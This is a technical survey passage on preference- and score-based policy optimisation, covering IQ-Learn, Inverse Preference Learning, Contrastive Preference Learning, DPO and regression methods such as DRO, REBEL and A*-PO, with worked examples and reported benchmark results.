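However, the loss grows exponentially when V is too low. In the example with α at 0.1, an estimate of V = 1 gives a loss of about 22,000 for the better action and 9 for the worse one. A single overestimated Q-value can therefore dominate the loss for a training batch, which makes a very small α hard to use even when it is theoretically valid.

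IQL's lopsided squared error is milder but gives a similar result. At τ = 0.7, a common setting, it gives V = 1.4 for these two actions, close to the soft value at α = 1.

### The inverse Bellman operator

The ordinary Bellman equation builds a Q-value from a reward and the value of the next state. Rearranging it gives the inverse Bellman operator, which returns the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

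If an action has a Q-value of 3 and always leads to the state in the table, and γ is 0.9, its implicit reward at α = 1 is 3 − 0.9 × 1.43 = 1.71. The same Q-value implies a reward of 1.26 at α = 0.1 and 2.06 at α = 10. A reward recovered from a Q-function therefore depends on the regularisation strength used to compute V, so reports of such rewards should include α (or τ). The calculation also requires an expectation over s′, but a log of past behaviour usually holds only one next state for each action, so the computed reward is a noisy estimate where transitions are random.

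The inverse Bellman operator comes from imitation learning, where the learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards or preferences. Earlier methods trained a reward function and a policy against each other, which was often unstable. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) replaced both with a single Q-function. Its softmax gives the policy, and applying the operator to it gives the reward. They proved that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one. This holds because the operator amounts to multiplying Q by the matrix I − γP, which is invertible whenever γ is below 1. Here P holds the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next.

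Despite the one-to-one match, an expert's behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Kang shows that adding any bounded function of the state to Q leaves the main terms of IQ-Learn's objective unchanged but changes the implied reward by the shaping described earlier. Identifying a unique reward requires a further condition, such as fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state.

IQ-Learn's penalty on the reward can also settle the choice, and its form determines how the method compares the learner with the expert. If the penalty is λ times the squared reward, the method minimises 1/(4λ) times the χ² divergence between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions, minus the learner's entropy. (The χ² divergence, like KL, measures the gap between two distributions.) A larger λ regularises the reward more strongly but gives the divergence less weight, so the learned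 policy is more random and follows the demonstrations less closely.

In the same paper, the recovered rewards correlated well with the true ones on standard benchmarks. This is useful evidence that a Q-function trained only to imitate can encode a sensible reward, although correlation does not test the reward's scale or constant offset.

### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the same operator to comparisons. An annotator watches two clips of behaviour, c_w and c_l, and prefers c_w. The usual approach would fit a reward network to such choices and then run offline reinforcement learning on its output. IPL puts the implicit reward of the Q-function, r_Q, straight into the Bradley–Terry model and minimises

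L(Q) = −E[log σ(Σ r_Q(s, a) over c_w − Σ r_Q(s, a) over c_l)] + λ E[r_Q(s, a)²].

The first term fits the choices. In the second, λ is the weight of a penalty on the squared implicit reward.

Computing r_Q takes a value function, and the right value function depends on Q, so training alternates between them:

1. Draw a batch of labelled comparisons and a batch of unlabelled transitions.
2. Adjust Q to reduce L(Q), using the current V to compute the implicit rewards.
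3. Adjust V to fit the new Q, with XQL's exponential loss or IQL's lopsided squared error.

The policy then imitates the actions in the data, weighting each by exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α). This step can be done once at the end of training, but Hejna and Sadigh update the policy throughout so that they can plot its progress. The unlabelled transitions help to fit V and control the size of the rewards, but are not used to fit the choices.

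#### Why the squared penalty is necessary

Adding 1 to every reward does not change the predicted choice between two clips of equal length, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 100 to every Q-value, because each Q-value is a discounted sum of all future rewards. Many offline algorithms improve the policy in steps that raise Q until it reaches its best value. If the implicit reward can drift upwards without changing the predicted choices, that best value can rise too, and training may never converge.

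The squared penalty removes this freedom, and can do so with little effect on how well the model fits the preferences. Suppose annotators always prefer one 64-step clip to another, and the penalty averages over the steps of both. The loss is lowest when every step of the preferred clip has the same small positive reward and every step of the other clip has its negative. At λ = 0.5, the clips' total rewards differ by about 7.7, so the model predicts the observed choice with a probability of 99.95%. At λ = 4, the difference is 5.9 and the probability is 99.7%. Increasing λ eightfold therefore hardly affects the fit, whereas adding 1 to every reward would raise the loss by λ. Hejna and Sadigh used λ = 0.5 for walking and hopping tasks and λ = 4 for robot arms.

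Inverse Preference Learning proves that, for problems small enough to store in a table, the penalised loss has a single minimum and IPL converges to the best policy for the corresponding reward. The proof is standard, since the problem becomes logistic regression with a squared penalty. But it requires a penalty on every possible state and action, and in practice the penalty covers only those in the dataset. Ordinary weight decay is not a good substitute, because the implicit reward depends on two networks, the one being trained and a more slowly updated copy that supplies the targets.

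#### The link to DPO

With only one decision, there is no next state, so the implicit reward is Q itself. At the optimum, Q equals α log(π/μ) + α log Z. The Z term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which gives the DPO loss. Hejna and Sadigh therefore describe DPO as a special case of IPL.

This holds for the preference term but not for the squared penalty, which standard DPO lacks. DPO does not need the penalty to remove the free constant, because probabilities must sum to one. A squared penalty would still limit the margin, which can otherwise grow without bound when all the labels agree.

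#### Benchmarks and the λ = 0 ablation

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets with real human preferences. In four, a simulated one-legged hopper or two-legged walker learns to move. In the other four, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can, and the demonstrations come from proficient operators ("ph") or from several operators of mixed skill ("mh"). Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons. The main baselines were an ordinary reward network followed by IQL, and Preference Transformer, which uses a much larger network to score whole clips. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

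| Dataset | Reward network + IQL | Preference Transformer | IPL | IPL with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 52.8 |
| walker-medium-replay | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| walker-medium-expert | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 | 58.8 |
| lift-ph | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 85.2 |
| lift-mh | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 52.6 |
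| can-ph | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| can-mh | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 13.8 |
| Average | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 38.0 |

Hejna and Sadigh say that IPL matches or beats the reward network on six of the eight datasets, counting scores within about 5% as equal. IPL scores higher on only two, and its average is 4.5 points lower, mostly because of one hopper dataset. Removing the reward network therefore seems to lower scores only slightly on most of these tasks. IPL matches Preference Transformer's average score with 0.28 million parameters instead of 2.9 million. Its results also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the reward network and 9.1 for Preference Transformer.

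The last column of the table shows a clearer effect. Removing the squared penalty lowered the score on all eight datasets and made the policy nearly useless on hopper-medium-replay, walker-medium-replay and can-mh. Hejna and Sadigh think this probably happened because, as their theory predicts, the implicit rewards kept growing and the Q-estimates exploded.

Including the penalty mattered much more than how strong it was. On a task in which a simulated arm opens a drawer, moderate changes in λ made little difference, and only large ones affected performance. The ablation is therefore strong evidence for having some penalty on the size of the rewards, but it provides no evidence that a stronger penalty is better. It also provides no direct evidence about KL penalties, since the experimenters did not change the settings that tie the policy to the data.

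In another experiment, Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 4,000 on five robot-arm tasks. A program made each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 4,000 comparisons, IPL succeeded at pressing a button 90% of the time, against 78% for the reward network. With 500, IPL succeeded 53% of the time, against 66% for the reward network. These figures come from the best point on each averaged learning curve, so they assume that someone knows when to stop training.

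That assumption matters especially for IPL because its Q-function has to fit the choices and the best policy at once, so the reward it optimises keeps changing. Performance often peaked before the end of training, and the IPL paper lists this instability as a core limitation. It is therefore safer to evaluate checkpoints during training than to rely on the final one.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

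*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts by disputing the assumption, used so far, that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips. In one clip it moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. Both clips have the same total reward, but most people would prefer the one in which the robot approaches the goal.

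The alternative is that people judge regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best behaviour from that point. Negative regret is the sum of the optimal advantages, A* = Q* − V*, and the probability of preferring c_w to c_l becomes

σ(Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) over c_w − Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) over c_l).

In the example, moving towards the goal has a higher advantage than moving away from it, so the model predicts the natural choice.

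*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the two assumptions give identical predictions when two clips start in the same state, end in terminal states and have deterministic transitions. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all these conditions, which is why DPO could be derived without choosing between the assumptions.

#### From advantage to log-probability

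CPL uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for randomness and has no reference policy. In this setting

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

For the two actions with Q-values of 2 and 0, and α = 1, the soft value is now log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127 because there is no μ to average over. The advantages are −0.127 and −2.127. The best policy gives the actions probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%, whose logarithms equal the advantages. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the log-ratio of π* to μ replaces the log-probability, as it did for tokens.

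Substituting a trainable policy for π* gives the CPL loss:

L = −E[log σ(α Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) over c_w − α Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) over c_l)].

CPL needs no reward network, value function or model of the environment. Training consists of running the policy over both clips, adding up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions and taking a gradient step, as in supervised learning. Because the probabilities at each state add to one, the constant that caused problems in IPL cannot drift. Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL recovers the expert's optimal policy from unlimited data, provided that people choose by regret.

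If the two clips being compared each have a single step and start in the same state, CPL with a reference policy reduces to DPO. With longer clips, it is a version of DPO for sequences of decisions.

#### The conservative weighting

Like DPO, CPL can reach its lowest loss with a policy that mostly takes actions the data never contain. Its remedy is to multiply the rejected clip's sum of log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1:

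L_λ = −E[log σ(α Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) over c_w − λα Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) over c_l)].

In an example with one-step clips and α = 1, one policy gives the preferred and rejected actions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Another gives them 0.04 and 0.02, leaving 94% for unseen actions. Both policies make the preferred action twice as likely as the rejected one, so the original loss is 0.41 for each. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.75 for the first policy, which stays closer to the data, and 1.51 for the second. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor now increases the loss, because the weighting makes the change in the preferred action's log probability count more than the change in the rejected action's.

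Unlike in IPL, smaller values of this λ are more conservative, and a value of 1 means no extra regularisation. Hejna and colleagues used 0.5 in most experiments. They also tried one version that adds a plain imitation term and another that uses the log-ratio to a reference policy, but found that the weighting without a reference gave the most consistently good results.

#### Results on robot tasks

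The main tests used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated arm performs tasks such as opening doors and picking objects from bins. The team collected clips from mediocre policies, most of which succeeded between 34% and 60% of the time, and obtained labels from a fully trained agent. Some datasets had 20,000 clips with one comparison for every two clips, while others had 2,500 clips with every possible pair compared.

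When the policy received the positions of objects directly, CPL beat a learned reward followed by IQL on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and did better still with dense ones. When the policy received camera images instead, CPL won on four tasks with dense comparisons and was about level with sparse ones. Training from images took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters with CPL, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters with the learned reward and IQL.

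These labels came from the regret model that CPL assumes, which makes the test favourable to CPL. Hejna and colleagues reply that the baseline should benefit too, because an advantage is an especially informative reward. That is true in principle, but human labels are a better check. The team also tested CPL on four walking and hopping datasets with human preferences. CPL scored 109 on hopper-medium-expert, where the reward-network baseline scored 89, but only 48 on walker-medium-replay, where the baseline scored 72. They suggest that the single annotator of the walker dataset followed a fixed set of rules and may not have judged by regret. Because there were so few human labels, they first trained a model to predict preferences and used it to label more pairs, so CPL did depend on an additional learned model in this test.

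They also compared CPL with KL-penalised PPO. Even with 3.84 million extra steps of fresh experience, PPO did not consistently beat CPL, and its results were very sensitive to the KL coefficient.

An implicit reward read from a policy can differ from one read from a value function, even when both come from the same well-trained agent. This matters to anyone who wants to use implicit rewards as measurements. The team needed the trained agent's advantages to create the labels, and the appendix describes several ways they tried to compute them: subtracting V from Q, multiplying the log-probability by α, or adding the true rewards along a clip to the change in value between its ends. These should agree for an optimal agent under deterministic dynamics, but they did not, even though the agent solved its tasks every time. The team chose the third method because it usually agreed best with the others.

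### What each method regularises

The papers use similar letters for coefficients that do different jobs.

| Method | Source of the reward | What the regulariser acts on | For a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio of policy to reference | Divergence from the reference, through the loss | Raise β |
| XQL | Supplied with the data | KL divergence from μ at each step | Raise α |
| IQ-Learn | Q and V | Size of the reward | Raise λ |
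| IPL | Q and V | Size of the reward, besides the KL-type settings of XQL or IQL | Raise λ |
| CPL | Log-probability of the policy | Probability of the actions in the data | Lower λ |

In practice, the strength of IPL's squared reward penalty and α have overlapping effects. Under the KL-constrained objective, the best policy depends only on the ratio of rewards to α, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling α. When IPL's penalty shrinks the rewards, it therefore also moves the extracted policy towards the data, even if α stays fixed. Raising both at once may produce a much more cautious policy than you would expect from either change alone.

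CPL's weighting also differs from a KL penalty in that it raises the probability of whatever actions the dataset contains, including mediocre ones, without comparing the policy to an earlier model. If the data are poor, it will hold the policy near poor behaviour, whereas a KL penalty towards an already improved reference model would hold it near better behaviour.

### Successors on control tasks

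Recent work has kept the implicit reward but changed the source of the labels, the role of the reference policy, or how the method enforces safety.

#### Swapping the reward and the reference

*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) introduces BPR, which maximises the log-probability of actions under a model of the behaviour in the data and penalises KL divergence from a policy proportional to exp(Q). Most methods instead maximise Q and penalise distance from the behaviour in the data. BPR draws two actions from the current policy and fits the difference in their log-probabilities by least squares, so the partition functions cancel, as in DPO.

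If μ is the behaviour model and λ is the weight on the KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to

μ(a|s)^(1/λ) exp(Q(s, a)).

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary KL-constrained solution with α = 1. Unexpectedly, a larger KL coefficient moves the policy further from the data, because when λ differs from 1 the reference is no longer the behaviour that produced the data. If the actions again have Q-values of 2 and 0, but the better one appears in the data only 10% of the time, BPR gives it a probability of 8% at λ = 0.5, 45% at λ = 1 and 71% at λ = 2.

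With λ = 1 throughout, BPR had the best score on five of six maze-navigation datasets. Of the two large mazes, in the one where IQL scored lower, BPR scored 70, compared with 40 for IQL and 60 for the strongest baseline. Changing λ to 0.5 or 2 lowered performance on several walking and hopping datasets, so the best value lay between those two. BPR learns from recorded rewards rather than human labels, so its lead over preference-based methods in the same tables does not come from a like-for-like comparison.

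#### Regret without a reference policy

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) continues CPL's use of regret in the maximum-entropy setting. Adding a function of the state to the Q-function does not change its version of regret, which avoids the ambiguity that Kang found in IQ-Learn. The paper also proves that maximising negative regret draws the learned policy towards the policies that produced the preferred clips, in effect combining their behaviour. This makes the method easy to interpret, but it also suggests that the result depends heavily on how good those clips are.

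#### Adding safety labels

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adds safety labels to CPL's reference-policy version. Annotators say which of two clips does the task better and, separately, whether each clip is safe. The paper's method, PreSa, fits the preferences while requiring the policy's log-ratios to also classify clips as safe or unsafe with an average probability of at least δ. A multiplier adjusts the weight of this constraint during training.

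PreSa kept the cost of unsafe behaviour within the limit on 14 of 17 simulated driving, navigation and movement tasks. A baseline that learned separate reward and cost models did so on four. PreSa usually earned less reward, as expected from a more cautious policy.

The paper's tests of its coefficients are more informative than its main result. Two of them, α and β, scale the log-ratios to the reference policy in the preference and safety terms. On a task where a ball must run quickly without leaving a safe region, the safety limit on cost was 1, and costs were 0.09, 0.10, 2.80 and 0.12 at α values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Changing β from 0.5 to 0.75 raised the cost from 0.09 to 2.67, and at β = 1 it was 0.09 again. A drone task also had its worst results at α = 0.6 and β = 0.75. Gong and colleagues nevertheless call the method robust to both coefficients. Someone who tried only two or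 three values could easily conclude that stronger regularisation helps, or that it hurts.

Raising δ had a much steadier effect. As δ rose from 0.55 to 0.95, the ball's cost fell at every step, from 1.94 to 0.09, while its reward fell from 0.35 to 0.19. When safety labels are available, constraining safety directly seems a more dependable way to get safe behaviour than staying close to a reference.

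The PreSa study also collected human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. Evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's drives to be safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference. With about 60 drives per method, the difference is roughly five drives, which is only weak evidence for using separate safety labels.

#### New labels and new kinds of policy

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses CPL to train policies on comparisons made by a vision-language model instead of a human annotator.

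*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) adapts CPL to flow policies, which produce an action by gradually transforming random noise. The researchers tested it on household tasks with a simulated robot arm, running 50 episodes per task with each of three seeds. On the task of putting two food items in a basket, the success rate was 18% for the pretrained policy, 37% for imitation of filtered examples and 65% for the preference method. On placing two mugs on two plates, filtered imitation reached 81% and the preference method 79%. Preferences can do much better than imitation on a task that the pretrained policy usually fails, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the CPL loss from the effect of how the preference pairs were generated.

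## Training on numerical scores instead of pairs

Much of the feedback available to developers scores one answer at a time. A user clicks thumbs-up, a rater gives a mark out of 10, or a program checks whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. DPO can use these scores only if developers first turn them into preference pairs. This discards the size of the gap between two scores, and every prompt that has only one answer or whose answers all scored the same.

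Training on the scores directly starts from the formula behind DPO:

β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The reward r(x, y) is now a known number. With only one scored answer, there is no second reward to subtract, so β log Z no longer cancels and training needs a value for it.

### Regression on the log-ratio

If we know β log Z, we can train the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the formula:

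L = E[(β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − (r(x, y) − β log Z(x)))²].

The best policy makes this loss zero for every answer, so it minimises the average loss over any set of answers. The data can therefore come from the current policy, an older one or a log of user feedback.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference model, so a sample of those answers gives an estimate. Suppose four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and β is 0.5. Then

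β log Z ≈ 0.5 ln[(e² + 3)/4] = 0.477,

or about 0.48. The target log-ratio is (1 − 0.477)/0.5 = 1.05 for the correct answer and −0.477/0.5 = −0.95 for each wrong one. Training should therefore multiply the correct answer's probability by about 2.85 and each wrong answer's by about 0.38. If a quarter of the reference model's answers are correct, the trained policy will be correct 71% of the time.

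This target is finite even though the score is certain, unlike DPO's margin, which has no finite target when all labels agree. If the policy overshoots, the loss pulls it back. A smaller β puts the target further from the reference policy. For the same problem, the policy answers correctly 29% of the time at β = 5, 48% at β = 1 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. Scoring answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 has the same effect as halving β.

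### Path consistency

The same regression appeared in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to language models. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, called their version path consistency learning. It comes from adding up the token-level formula for the best policy along any stretch of tokens from state s₀ to state s_d, which leaves only the soft values at the two ends:

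V(s₀) = Σ [r(s, a) − β log (π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))] + V(s_d).

Path consistency learning adjusts π and V to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, using paths from the current policy or from old data. The original method rewarded randomness and had no reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 successor, Trust-PCL, which replaces the reward for randomness with a relative-entropy penalty and so comes closest to the language model version. For a complete answer, V(s_d) is zero and V(s₀) is β log Z, and substituting these values gives the squared loss above.

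*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) restates the converse, that any policy and value function that satisfy the one-step condition for every state and action are optimal. We can therefore learn the missing value together with the policy.

### Learning the missing value

A log of user feedback may hold only one answer per prompt, so the value must come from a model that generalises across prompts. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains a value network V(x) alongside the policy on the squared loss. They proved that if the data cover every answer the reference model can give, the loss has a single minimum, at the best policy and V = β log Z. Any other V would produce probabilities that do not add to one.

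Real data do not meet that condition. If a prompt has only one recorded answer, the policy can fit its score exactly for almost any V by making the answer more or less likely. V then depends on what the network learned from other prompts.

V also does more here than the baselines in ordinary policy-gradient methods, which subtract a typical reward to reduce noise. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged when the answers come from the current policy, but not when they come from a fixed dataset. For example, if all ratings were positive and V were zero, training would push towards a higher probability for every recorded answer, good or bad.

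Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels without a value network. A language model judge preferred DRO's answers 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. The comparison somewhat favours DRO, because it used the numerical ratings themselves, while KTO used only whether each rating was above or below the batch average.

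They varied β, the regularisation strength, on the smaller model. With ratings scaled to a variance of 1, DRO beat the starting model 70.5% of the time at β = 0.1, 78.9% at β = 1 and 76.6% at β = 5. KTO's win rates at the same settings were 63.5%, 61.9% and 67.5%. Of these three values, DRO did best at β = 1 and KTO at β = 5, although both methods were trained on the same data.

#### A value for every token

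*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced OREO, which applies path consistency from every token to the end of the answer. A value network learns to predict the final reward minus β times the log-ratios of the tokens still to come. The policy's loss adjusts one token's log-ratio at a time and treats the later ones as constants. A wrong step in a solution should lower the value at that point, which gives the policy a signal of where the mistake happened.

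They tested OREO on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath. The scores are percentages of problems solved. Rejection sampling here means fine-tuning on only the correct solutions.

| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
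| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO did worse when it applied the condition only to whole answers instead of at the token level, so some of the gain probably comes from assigning credit within an answer. OREO also adds an explicit KL penalty to its policy loss to stabilise training, so it is hard to attribute all of the gain over DPO to using scores.

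The policy and the value can share one network, as in one variant of Nachum and colleagues' path consistency learning. For language models, separate networks have worked better. In shorter DRO runs, models trained with separate networks beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a shared network. Wang and colleagues compared their value network with the values implied by the policy's log-ratios. After one faulty addition, the network's value fell from 0.82 to 0.39, while the policy's log-ratios barely reflected the error. They show only a few such cases, and suggest that a single layer of next-token probabilities is too limited to express values well.

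### Taking differences between answers

Two scored answers to the same prompt make the value network unnecessary. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the difference between the answers' log-ratios to the difference between their scores:

L = E[(β log [π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)] − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))²].

Z cancels exactly, as it does in DPO. The reference is π_t, the policy at the start of the current training round. In the four-sample example, a correct and a wrong answer differ by 1 in score, so the target margin is 1/0.5 = 2, with no need to estimate Z. This matches the targets found earlier, since 1.05 + 0.95 = 2.

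Training on pairs requires a second answer for every update. On hard problems, many pairs also contain little information. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about 90% of its pairs have equal scores, and these pairs only train the policy to keep the two answers' relative probabilities as they were.

### Estimating Z by sampling

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate β log Z directly. Their method, A*-PO, works in two stages:

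1. Before training, sample N answers to each prompt from the reference model, score them, and compute β log of the average of exp(r/β).
2. During training, sample one answer per prompt from the current policy and take a gradient step on the squared loss, using the stored estimate.

The first stage needs no gradients and can run in parallel, and the second needs neither a value network nor several fresh answers per prompt.

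#### Why a small β makes the estimate noisy

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the reference model solves a problem 25% of the time. Four samples will all be wrong 32% of the time, and the estimate of β log Z is then 0. If the policy later finds a correct answer, its target multiplier is exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 this is 7.4 instead of the true 2.85, which is a tolerable error. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million instead of 4. When β is small, the average of exp(r/β) depends almost entirely on the rare high scores, and a small sample often contains none.

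Brantley and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. The sampling error depends on the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v, where v is the reference model's lowest success rate on any prompt. At β = 0.5 the first term is 6.4, which keeps the error moderate even on hard problems. At small β only the success rate limits the error, so the estimate is reliable only for problems that the reference model already solves fairly often.

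In practice the team used two values of β, 0.5 for the estimate (with N = 8) and 0.001 for training, so the theory for a single β does not describe this version. With those settings, the example's correct answer has a target log-ratio of (1 − 0.477)/0.001 = 523. No policy can raise every correct answer's probability that much, so the regression never gets near its target. Because each batch comes from the current policy, the stored value acts mainly as a baseline, and the method behaves much like an ordinary policy gradient with a very weak KL penalty.

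Raising the coefficient used for the estimate moves the estimate towards the average score, 0.25 in the example, while lowering it moves the estimate towards 1 if any sample was correct. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved as the team lowered the coefficient towards 1/8, which gives an estimate of 0.83 in the example. The team expects still smaller values to hurt, because the policy could not score as high as the estimate.

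#### Results on maths problems

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems. The baselines were PPO, REBEL and GRPO, a PPO-like method that compares each answer's score with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model the results were:

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Training hours | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
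| Base model | 62.8% | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

A*-PO's lead over REBEL is eight problems out of 500, and another method scored slightly higher with the two smaller models. The evidence that A*-PO saves time is stronger. GRPO was a weak baseline because it used only two answers per prompt.

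Dropping prompts on which all eight reference samples were wrong cut the training time of the 3-billion-parameter model by 28% and gave the best accuracy in that test. Brantley and colleagues present the filter as a way to skip problems too hard to learn from. The filter also removes the prompts for which the estimate of Z is worst.

### Replacing Z with the average score

The training objective of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, avoids the exponential by subtracting the average score of a group of answers instead of β log Z. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces this loss to a 2023 method called Advantage-induced Policy Alignment.

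The average score is easy to estimate but too low unless every answer scores the same. In the example it is 0.25 instead of 0.48. The targets would multiply the correct answer's probability by 4.48 and each wrong one's by 0.61, bringing the total to 158%. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so no policy can meet all the targets, and the one that minimises the loss gives correct answers 60% of the time instead of 71%.

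*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited samples, this compromise is the exact solution when the penalty combines KL with a χ² divergence. The χ² term punishes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. It persists when β is small and slows learning most when few answers are correct. At β = 0.05, the exact target in the example divides each wrong answer's probability by about 120 million, while the average-score version divides it by about 150.

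They compared the two versions on 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models, scoring correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. In each round, they sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems and then made 16 updates, so most updates used answers from an outdated policy. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, over 32 attempts per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for outdated data at the level of whole answers.

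| Method | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient on fresh answers | 18.5% | – |
| Regression with average score | 17.6–19.6% | 42.6–44.0% |

The regression matched the policy gradient while running about 4.5 times faster per token, because it generated answers in large batches. On the larger model, the regression tied with GSPO, so its large lead over plain GRPO partly reflects GRPO's known trouble with models of that type. The ranges come from different values of β. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.005 and 0.02 both gave 19.6% and 0.01 gave 17.6%, so there is no trend with β.

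The version that estimated log Z from the same samples was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimate. Another possible explanation is that this version's target, even when computed exactly, pushes wrong answers down far harder. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but under either one, raising the nominal penalty β did not make up for a poor regression target.

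*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) reaches a similar view of A*-PO and its successor OAPL. It argues that training without correcting for outdated data works because the real target is more cautious than the exponential formula implies, especially for high-scoring answers and small β. The target is also sensitive to how one computes the subtracted value, which would explain why both methods use a larger β for that step than for training.

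### Fixed and moving references

The methods also differ in which policy they use as the reference, and this changes the meaning of β.

| Method | Source of β log Z | Scored answers per prompt | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Value network | One, from any source | Fixed |
| OREO | Value network at every token | One, from any source | Fixed |
| REBEL | Cancels | Two | Latest policy |
| A*-PO | Estimate from reference samples | Eight beforehand, then one per update | Fixed |
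| Kimi k1.5 | Average score instead | A group | Latest policy |

With a fixed reference, β determines where training should end, but when each round uses the latest policy as its reference, β determines the size of each step. In the example, an exact update at β = 0.5 raises the share of correct answers from 25% to 71%. Two more such rounds raise it to 95% and then 99%. Running k exact rounds at β gives the same policy as running one at β/k with the original reference.

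*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) introduced OAPL, whose reference is the slightly outdated copy of the model that generates the answers. *KARL* (2026) uses OAPL to train search agents, replacing the reference after each large batch. The paper reports stable training of large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, without the extra corrections that GRPO has needed for them.

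*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer a moving reference. With a fixed reference, the policy can improve much only if the penalty is weak. The paper constructs a problem in which a basic policy gradient with a weak penalty and a fixed reference makes the best answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially long to recover. With a moving reference, a strong penalty can keep each step safe without limiting the total improvement. The paper proves that REBEL and the Kimi objective in this setting reach near-optimal reward in a reasonable number of steps, for simplified policies that learn only a last layer on fixed features.

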